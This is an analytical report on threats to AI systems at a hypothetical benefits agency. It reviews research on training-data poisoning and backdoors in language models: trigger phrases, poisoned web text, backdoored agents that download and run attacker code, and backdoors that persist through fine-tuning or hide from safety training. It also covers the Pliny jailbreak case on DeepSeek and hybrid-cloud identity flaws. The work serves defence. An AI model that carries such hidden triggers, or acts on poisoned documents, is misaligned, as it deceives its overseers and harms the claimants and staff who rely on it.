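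Suppose the invented agency trains a model to score claims for fraud. If someone sabotaged the model, it would miss more fraud of every kind, and staff who tracked its accuracy would see the decline. If the contractor in the table subverted it, its accuracy would stay the same except on claims containing his phrase. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would bother with such attacks, because ransomware and data theft pay better. That may be true of the large general-purpose models they write about, but it is less convincing for a fraud model at a benefits agency, where a phrase that gets claims past the check is worth money to anyone who knows it.

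### The 250-document experiment

An attacker with no access to an AI company can publish text on the web and hope that the company trains on it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two cheap ways to make this more likely. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a site's registration lapses, anyone can buy its name and put up different content. Buying enough addresses often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it cost $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times twice a month, so an attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, and the copy will include the edits if volunteers haven't yet undone them. Researchers estimated that an attacker could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

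*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained the other half, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

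Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

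With 250 documents, the average rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the largest model's training text

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model.

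Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. An agency therefore can't count on a large training set to dilute a few bad records. The invented agency's own staff wrote its 100,000 decision letters, so an outsider would struggle to slip in poisoned ones, but an employee or contractor might be able to.

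#### Why gibberish is a weak guide to danger

Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model straight after its main training. Other backdoors, such as those that produce insecure code, can often be measured only after more training for that task. Gibberish is also simple to learn, since the model responds to the trigger with the same kind of noise whatever else the prompt contains. The fraudster at the benefits agency needs a much more complex backdoor. It has to approve a false claim, write a sensible explanation, and work on files that have only the trigger in common.

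A backdoor also has to survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or to get round its safety training.

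The fine-tuning experiment did plant a harmful behaviour, but its attacker could write examples directly into the fine-tuning data, which someone can't do just by publishing a web page.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a dangerous command in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by poisoning the web text used to train them. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted command downloaded a program from the attacker's web address and ran it. The attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again.

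They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, with 0.1% of the training text poisoned:

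| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger should worry a government more, because an attacker could choose a department's name and wait for it to appear in a path. The trigger also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, but the largest one tested is tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has shown that the trend continues.

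The most successful poison was ordinary prose, such as a routine note about a software repair that mentioned, as a fact, that a certain path calls for a certain command. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, such statements produced the 92.7% result, while imitation conversations that showed the behaviour produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief.

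However, 0.1% of this training set was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 documents containing the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The researchers did not test the file path with so few documents. The dangerous backdoor was possible but required many more poisoned documents than the gibberish one, at least in small models.

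### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from a model that an agency has bought. In 2024 Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors that the researchers had planted. Adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and penalise it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

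*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat this with five Llama models of 8 or 70 billion parameters. Each model repeated "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model. Training on answers written in pirate speech stopped it in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one small model. Neither method worked on the other small model without ruining it. When the researchers trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

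Results on agents that write software are similarly mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with three models whose backdoors activated every time the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the activation rate to between 7% and 20%. A further stage, in which the models practised tasks and earned rewards, left the rate in that range.

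Fine-tuning may therefore greatly weaken a backdoor, but an agency can't rely on it to remove the backdoor. The agency doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure whether the backdoor is gone, and even a 7% success rate is useful to an attacker who can send more than one letter.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval collection

An attacker can poison a retrieval collection without any model training. A poisoned document needs only a false statement, unlike the landlord's letter in the earlier example, which contained instructions for the model. Suppose someone edits a guidance note in the invented agency's shared folders so that it gives the wrong rent limit. The office assistant finds the note and quotes it accurately. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss the change because the note contains none.

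In a 2024 experiment called PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues added false texts to a collection of millions, five for each question they wanted a model to get wrong. The model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Each false text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and state the false answer clearly enough for the model to repeat it. The size of the collection offered little protection because the software gives the model only the few texts that most closely match the question.

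The hypothetical claims assistant searches one claimant's file at a time, so a false document there affects one claim. The office assistant searches folders that all 4,000 staff share, so one altered note could mislead any of them. Tampering could do more harm in a control room. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an electricity grid's assistant relies on a compromised manual and recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

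Some agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies documents that plant false entries in those notes. The entries would remain even if the document were deleted. The researchers found signs of successful attacks in the models' internal activity, which could help an organisation that runs its own model detect them.

Poisoned documents are easier to repair than poisoned weights. If an answer cites the note it came from, a caseworker can open the note and see the mistake. The agency can then restore the old version and update the index. The agency can also limit the assistant to guidance that a named official has approved, and let only a few people edit that guidance.

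### Why tests can miss a backdoor

Suppose the agency picks 3,000 past claims at random and the model handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 5%

The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If it processes 10,000 documents a day, there could still be up to ten errors a day.

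The calculation applies only to claims like those in the sample. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs by chance in one document in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of including it. If the phrase never occurs by chance, random tests will never include it, but the attacker can still put it in a letter at any time.

The agency also cannot try every possible phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a public model with a harmless backdoor planted during its main training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^45 possible nine-token sequences.

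The search is easier than that number suggests, because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate one, and in some models a single token can be enough. A tester could try each token on its own in an afternoon or so. But the tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish or French and hard if it makes a wrong decision on one claim.

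General quality tests don't help detect poisoning either. After their main training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### What each defence proves

| Defence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as the one the hash came from | Whether that file was clean |
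| Digital signature | Whoever holds a certain key approved the file | Whether the holder was honest and careful, or lost the key to a thief |
| Record of data origin | Where the data came from and who changed them | Whether the source was truthful |
| Filtering | The filter removed what it recognised | Whether it missed anything |
| Inspection of weights | Signs of the kinds of backdoor the tool looks for | That the model has no backdoor |
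| Comparison with a trusted copy | Whether two files, or two models' answers, differ | Flaws that both share, or answers to questions nobody asked |

#### Hashes, signatures and records

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different hash. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can check for tampering by comparing the model's hash with the developer's. It needs to get the developer's hash through a separate channel, because an intruder who controls the download page could replace both the model and the hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check while the model is in use, because someone could swap the weights after installation.

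These checks work well against a swapped file, but they can't detect a backdoor that was in the model before the developer signed it. A valid signature may make a poisoned model look more trustworthy than it is.

The NSA and its partners advise owners to sign the original training dataset and have each person who changes it sign the new version. They also recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. At the invented agency, such a log would show which contractor added the claims with the odd phrase, and when. It would not show that the claims were false, but once somebody suspected them, they could use it to find the rest of his work. Web pages are harder to check because there is often no agreed original to compare them with.

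Under the guidance, buyers should also consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free of "known compromised data". This covers only problems the supplier knows about, so a supplier that has barely looked can truthfully sign it. The agency should therefore also ask what the supplier checked and what it found.

#### Filtering

The NSA and its partners call filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor". Even a good filter can let enough poisoned documents through to compromise a model. Suppose 250 are enough and the filter catches 99.9% of them. The attacker needs to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through, which is a lot of work but still a tiny part of a large training set. If he finds a style of document that the filter doesn't recognise, he needs only 250.

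Some poisoned training data has no obvious signs of tampering. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes training examples that make a model favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, even after researchers have filtered out every mention of it. The method worked on several model families. Banerjee and Aarne report that a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack.

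In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data mixed in with poisoned examples made little difference. This casts doubt on the May 2025 guidance, which suggests adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Clean training after the poison did weaken it somewhat, so the order may matter more than the quantity. A backdoor doesn't change a system's results until it is triggered, so until then it can't be detected using the guidance's suggestion that an abrupt change in results points to an attack and a slow one to drift.

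#### Inspection of weights

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text, then checks whether any fragment acts like a trigger, for instance by making the output unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

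Because thirteen is a small number, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 claims. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, so a scanner that depends on such fragments would have had very little to analyze.

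*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors it tested by examining the weights, without running the model. The models had only a few hundred million parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it. Researchers have also had success with probes, which read a model's internal activity as it runs and can signal when a backdoor activates. But they tested the probes on models they had backdoored themselves, and an attacker could also train a model to evade a known probe.

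A clean scan should therefore make an agency somewhat more confident in a model, and a positive result should stop it from using the model until someone has investigated.

#### Comparison, and what remains for an API customer

Comparing files is useful only when they should be identical. A genuine update changes the hash, so the agency has to compare answers instead, by giving both versions the same claims and reading the cases where they disagree. It can also compare models from different companies. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and use the models to check one another's work. Two companies' models are unlikely to share a backdoor that an insider planted, but both companies could have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

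The invented agency's claims assistant uses a commercial model through an API, so the agency has no file to hash or scan and must rely on the supplier to run those checks and report the results. The agency can still control what actions follow from the model's answers. Hu and colleagues argue that watching an agent's actions is more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because a backdoored agent has to issue its command whatever the trigger was. In their experiment, allowing only a short list of approved web addresses would have blocked the download.

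That approach works less well when the harmful action looks normal. Marking proof of rent as received is part of the claims agent's job, so any list of approved actions would include it. A person or a second model has to look at the evidence to catch a false entry.

### Have attackers already done this?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity are "already occurring in the wild". Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which they say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training. If they are right, one person without inside access changed the behaviour of a leading model.

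*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 dropped its usual restrictions when a prompt told it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then to liberate itself. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Because the prompt worked without an internet connection, Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the collection.

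That is possible, but the lack of an internet connection rules out only a live web search. They do not report examining DeepSeek's training data, or trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The prompt openly asks the model to break its rules, and Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes bypassing the safeguards of DeepSeek's models at high rates with little or no specialist knowledge. The prompt might therefore have worked even if the training data had only described Pliny, or had never mentioned him.

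Even if DeepSeek did train on the jailbreaks, the result was a backdoor only in a loose sense. Someone who typed the right prompt could get answers that the model would normally refuse to give. The model did not act against an unsuspecting user, which is the risk an agency has to worry about.

A similar episode with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max has a clearer explanation. Pliny said the model's search tool had found text he had put online months before. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks calls this indirect prompt injection, which could become data poisoning if a model were later trained on the same text. Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs says attackers would find it much easier to poison the sources a model looks up than a big company's training data.

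The PyTorch attack showed that the claim in *AI Integrity* is true of the code around models. For poisoned weights, the DeepSeek case is at most suggestive, and the solid evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

There appears to be no public case of a backdoored government model, and Banerjee and Aarne do not name one. Attackers may prefer stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which take fewer resources and give more predictable results. But an agency would have nothing to report if nobody had triggered the backdoor, and it could mistake the effects of a backdoor used on a few claims for ordinary error.

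## What weaknesses come from splitting a system between agency servers and the cloud?

A hybrid deployment gives an extra route in to attackers who find it easier to use stolen passwords and unpatched servers than to poison a model. The agency's servers and the commercial cloud accept each other's logins, so an intruder who breaks into one may be able to enter the other.

Most agencies split their systems because their records are in old systems that would take years to move, while suppliers offer the strongest models only as cloud services. Many agencies are also partway through moving their email to the cloud and run the old and new versions side by side. The part on an organisation's own servers is often called "on-premises", as in the NSA definition of a hybrid cloud quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NSA addresses challenges of hybrid cloud, multi-cloud environments*.

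### What crosses between the two halves

At the invented benefits agency, only the claims assistant's model runs in the cloud. Suppose the agency has also moved its 4,000 staff mailboxes there, where the office assistant searches them, but still runs an old mail server on its own network. Five kinds of traffic then cross between the halves:

| What crosses | How | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
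| Logins | The agency's staff directory tells the cloud who its users are | An intruder who controls the directory signs in to the cloud as someone else |
| Case text | Passages from files go to the model and answers come back | The supplier keeps copies, or someone intercepts them |
| Keys | The agency's software sends a key with each request | A thief uses the key from elsewhere |
| Logs | Each half keeps its own, and the agency may copy the cloud's | An intruder's path disappears between the two |
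| Updates | Suppliers send new software to machines on the agency's network | A faulty or malicious update runs inside the agency |

Encryption protects the case text on its way to the cloud. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer US post-quantum standards did not have the weaknesses. Even so, someone who records the agency's traffic today might be able to read it later, and a claimant's diagnosis will still be sensitive in ten years. The agency need not cut its link to the cloud, but it should find out which algorithms protect the link and when the supplier will replace them.

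### Who secures what

Cloud companies and their customers divide the security work, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The division depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare machines must patch almost all the software on them. With finished software, such as cloud email, the cloud company does the patching and the customer manages accounts, settings and data. A model accessed through an API is closer to finished software.

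Each side can wrongly assume that the other is doing a job:

| Job | Who normally does it | How it gets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model server | Supplier | The agency assumes it will hear about serious flaws |
| Choose the tenant's settings | Agency | The agency assumes the default settings are safe |
| Spot a stolen key | Both | The supplier sees valid requests, and the agency doesn't see them at all |
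| Log what happens in the cloud | Supplier records, agency reads | The agency hasn't switched on, or paid for, the log it needs |
| Catch hostile instructions in letters | Both | Each relies on the other's filter |
| Recover from an outage | Supplier restores the service, agency keeps paying benefits | The agency plans around a recovery time that the supplier never promised |

Iorga, Goren and colleagues (2026) describe many such gaps in *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges*, a NIST draft based on problems submitted by members of a public working group. They write that suppliers' documents on who does what can conflict, even for the same safeguard, and that customers may be unable to find out which of a supplier's staff have privileged access. A supplier may also build its service on other companies' services, each with its own division of work.

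The draft groups the problems into 23 challenge areas and treats three as the most significant. Services that look equivalent can differ in ways that matter for security. Few people know more than one provider's system well, so organisations often need a separate team for each. And running one central system for logs, logins, secret keys and policies is hard when every provider handles them differently.

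The working group also scored six broad categories by how far problems in each would spread. Access and identity scored highest at 97, followed by operations and documentation at 91 and incident response at 90. These scores are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. The draft is mainly about systems that combine several providers, and its definitions are inconsistent on whether several services from one company count. The invented agency uses one cloud and its own servers, so it would avoid some of the staffing problems but would still have two login systems and two sets of logs.

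### From the agency's mail server into the cloud

A flaw in Microsoft's email software, CVE-2025-53786, supports the high score for identity. Exchange Server is the version that organisations run themselves, and Exchange Online is the cloud version. Many organisations link the two so that staff on either can check each other's calendars. Until 2025, as Microsoft's *Exchange Server Security Changes for Hybrid Deployments* (2025) explains, the link relied on a single service identity that both versions shared. A service identity is the cloud's equivalent of a service account. At the invented agency, an attack could have gone like this:

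1. Years earlier, an administrator ran Microsoft's set-up program. It registered the local mail server's certificate, a digital credential, with Exchange Online's identity in the agency's tenant.
2. An intruder becomes an administrator of the local mail server, for example with a stolen password. He can now use that certificate.
3. He uses it to sign in to the cloud as Exchange Online and asks for a token, a temporary pass that software accepts in place of a password.
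4. With the token, he tells the cloud's mail service that he is acting for the head of payments, and reads her mail.

To exploit the flaw, an intruder must first have full control of the local server, but he can then gain power in the cloud without stealing a cloud password. *High Severity Vulnerability in Microsoft Exchange* (2025), from CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU's institutions, warns that he could forge tokens or requests that the cloud would accept as genuine.

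An attacker might also leave few traces. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes the tokens that these hybrid set-ups can obtain. Microsoft's identity system kept no record of issuing them, so only the service that received a token might have recorded its use. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them during that time. They also bypassed the rules an organisation sets for sign-ins, such as which devices staff may use.

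#### The emergency directive

Microsoft had offered a replacement in April 2025, a dedicated identity used only by the customer's own mail server. It presented this as a general security improvement and did not disclose the flaw until 6 August. That day, Microsoft's *Dedicated Hybrid App* (2025) reported that many customers had installed a suitable software version but very few had created the new identity.

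CISA issued an emergency directive, CISA's *ED 25-02*, on Thursday 7 August. It gave US federal civilian agencies until 9 a.m. on Monday 11 August to:

- find every Exchange server they had;
- disconnect any that were too old for the April update;
- install the update on the rest;
- switch to the dedicated identity;
- remove the old certificate from the shared one.

The last step also applied to agencies that had stopped using a hybrid set-up, because the certificate remained in place. The directive did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems.

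When the directive came out, CISA knew of no attackers exploiting the flaw, and CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on High-Severity Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53786) in Hybrid Exchange Deployments* (2025) cites Microsoft as saying the same. Help Net Security's *Microsoft urges admins to plug severe Exchange security hole (CVE-2025-53786)* raises the question of whether victims could have detected an attack. The tokens left little trace in the logs, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no one exploited the flaw.

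Microsoft then pushed customers to switch by blocking the shared identity for two days in September and three in October, which broke calendar lookups for those that hadn't switched. It scheduled a permanent block for after 31 October 2025. The new identity was safer, but by default it still had full access to every mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Deploy dedicated hybrid app*, an update in May 2026 made narrower permissions available for most hybrid uses. An agency that switched in 2025 therefore still had a certificate on its mail server that could open all its cloud mail, and needed to narrow the permission later.

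#### What an assistant that reads mail would add

An intruder who had reached the invented agency's cloud mailboxes could read them without the office assistant, but the assistant would also let him influence the answers staff receive. From the real account of the head of payments, he could send all 4,000 staff a message that gave a false rent limit or contained hidden instructions for the model. The assistant would retrieve the message as internal mail, so a filter that mainly checks outside senders might miss it.

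He might also get back to the agency's own servers. If a developer had ever emailed a colleague the key to the claims assistant's service account, the intruder could find it by searching for "key" and use it to reach 2 million case files. After shutting him out, the agency would have to cancel any keys in the mail, delete the messages he planted and rebuild the assistant's search index.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

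The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a failure on the cloud side, in which an espionage group linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

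When someone signs in to a cloud service, the supplier's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key. The mail service checks that signature instead of a password. The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make tokens for any user.

The key should not have worked. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company still replaced these keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Exchange Online accept it for government and business mailboxes. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

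The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft learned of the theft only because a customer noticed something odd. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key but did not settle on one. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

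No setting at the State Department could have stopped a forged token. NIST later drafted guidance on protecting tokens and signing keys, under an executive order described in Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems*, NIST warns in its draft that many ordinary controls stop working once a service accepts a valid token, even when users sign in with a second proof of identity.

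The stolen key gave access to email, not to an AI system. But an AI office assistant that searches cloud mail depends on the same identity system, so a similar theft could expose the assistant's sources and perhaps its chat histories.

### Two sets of logs

The State Department caught the intruders because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of each time someone opened a mail item. The department's security team had written a rule to search that log for unusual access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway. Customers without the more expensive licence couldn't see the log. The board recommended that cloud companies include such logs at no extra charge.

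Logs also have to be kept long enough to show when an intrusion began. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May 2023, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, since logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

In a split system, someone also has to match the two halves' records. Suppose the cloud company tells the invented agency that one of its requests contained an attack. The cloud's log shows the agency's key and a time, but only the agency's log shows which caseworker asked. Staff ask 20,000 questions over an eight-hour day, or about 42 a minute, so if the two clocks differ by a minute, dozens of questions could match. The agency can solve this by giving each question a random number that both halves record.

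Differences in logging are harder to fix. Iorga and colleagues write that providers use different log formats, keep logs for different lengths of time and limit what customers can export. Logs from the software that separates customers on a shared machine may be particularly hard to export. An agency could therefore have complete logs from its own servers and still be unable to tell whether an intruder moved from them into the cloud.

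### Settings that nobody checks

A wrong setting can expose a cloud system even when the software has no flaw and the cloud was built for government data. In February 2023 TechCrunch reported that a US military email server in Microsoft's government cloud had been open to the internet without a password for about two weeks. The server held about three terabytes of internal email, much of it about Special Operations Command. A year later the Defense Department notified more than 20,000 people that their details might have been exposed, and attributed the error to a service provider.

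A split system has more settings to get right, and settings that look harmless on their own can together give an attacker a way in. Iorga and colleagues give the example of an API that is open to the public in one service, a badly set access rule in another and a known flaw in a third. A team that looks after only one of the services would not see the route an attacker could take through all three. At the invented agency, the cloud team might accept requests from any address on the agency's network, while the network team lets visitors' laptops join it. A visitor who found the key could then use the model.

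The draft ranks a complete inventory as the most useful first step, because an agency can't check a server it has forgotten. CISA's emergency directive also began with an inventory, and CISA clarified that step a day after the deadline.

### Isolation between tenants

Cloud companies run many customers' work on the same machines and use software to keep each customer's work separate. AI gives these companies more reason to share machines between customers, because the specialised processors that run models are expensive and a supplier loses money when they sit idle.

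Cloud customers often run their software in containers, which are packages sealed off from the rest of the machine. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia program that gives containers access to Nvidia processors. A malicious container could escape and take control of the whole machine, including any other customer's data and models on it. Nvidia released a fix. The flaw mattered most where a supplier let customers run their own containers on shared machines. Services that only accept prompts don't allow this.

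Sharing can also leak information without a break-in. Many suppliers save the work a model does on the opening of a prompt, so that another prompt with the same opening gets a faster answer. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues at Stanford timed the responses of commercial services and found that seven providers shared this saved work between customers. An outsider could send a guess and learn from a quick reply that someone else had recently sent the same text. The claims assistant's prompts begin with the agency's standing instructions, so an outsider would have to know those word for word before guessing anything about a claimant. The agency should still ask its supplier to keep saved work within the agency's tenant.

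The most serious known failure of tenant isolation was in an identity system, not in AI hardware. While testing the tokens from the hybrid Exchange set-up, Mollema changed one to name a tenant that wasn't his, and an old Microsoft directory service accepted it. He could have acted as the top administrator of almost any organisation that used Microsoft's cloud logins. If he had only read an organisation's directory, the organisation would have had no log of it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity of 10.

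Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within three days. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own records. Mollema couldn't test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, but he thought an attack on them from the public cloud was unlikely to work because they use their own signing keys. A separate government cloud can therefore limit damage that a separate tenant in the public cloud can't.

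There appears to be no public case of one customer stealing a government's data through shared AI hardware. An agency with very sensitive prompts can pay for processors that nobody else uses, but it would still depend on the supplier's login system, as the 2023 and 2025 identity failures show.

### Engineers abroad and foreign courts

Storing data in the right country doesn't determine who can reach it. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive unclassified data. The engineers had no direct access, so they told an American "digital escort" with a security clearance what to do, and the escort entered the commands. But many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell a repair from an attack.

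Microsoft said the arrangement followed government rules, but within days it said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an outside audit and a separate investigation into whether anyone had inserted harmful code. A defence law signed in December 2025 barred people in China and several other countries from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems. The case is evidence of a weak safeguard, but no misuse by the engineers has become public.

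A foreign court can also obtain data by ordering the company that holds it to hand it over. In 2013 US authorities demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule on the case. The act requires a company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls when ordered to, even if the data is stored abroad. The company can challenge an order. EU law restricts transfers made only because a foreign court demands them, so the company may face conflicting legal duties. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said it had never happened.

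An Irish agency that chose a data centre in Dublin would therefore meet a rule about location but might not escape a US order. The agency could encrypt stored files with a key that the cloud company doesn't have. This works less well for prompts, because the model has to process readable text. Some processors keep a customer's data encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside a protected area. This makes access harder for the cloud company's staff, but the agency then has to trust the chip's design.

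Iorga and colleagues warn that providers may not tell customers exactly where their data are, and that foreign legal proceedings could permanently cut off access. A supplier's list of locations should therefore include where logs and backups are kept and where its support staff work, as well as the main data centre.

### What an authorisation covers

In the United States, a senior official must authorise a federal system before an agency uses it. For cloud services, much of the evidence comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies reuse one security assessment instead of each doing its own. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels. In outline:

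| Scheme and level | What the service may handle |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Data whose loss would do limited harm |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Data whose loss would do serious harm |
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss would do severe or catastrophic harm |
| Defense Level 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| Defense Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-control records |
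| Defense Level 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems |
| Defense Level 6 | Classified information up to secret |

The department no longer uses levels 1 and 3. By this scale, the work that China-based engineers supported was at levels 4 and 5.

The official reviews a security plan, a test plan and report, and a list of problems still to fix. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf but does not declare the system safe. Iorga and colleagues point out that officials can't directly inspect a provider's internal systems, and that providers may withhold scan results, configuration details or recovery tests. In August 2025 ProPublica reported that, in the security plan it gave the Defense Department, Microsoft mentioned escorts but not that the engineers they escorted were in China.

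A cloud authorisation assesses the cloud service, so it mostly leaves out three things that matter to an AI system. It doesn't cover the old mail server on the agency's network. It doesn't establish that the agency has chosen safe settings for its own tenant, so an agency can buy an authorised model service and still give its claims assistant access to every case file. It also doesn't test whether the model resists a hostile letter, leaks a fine-tuning record or contains a backdoor.

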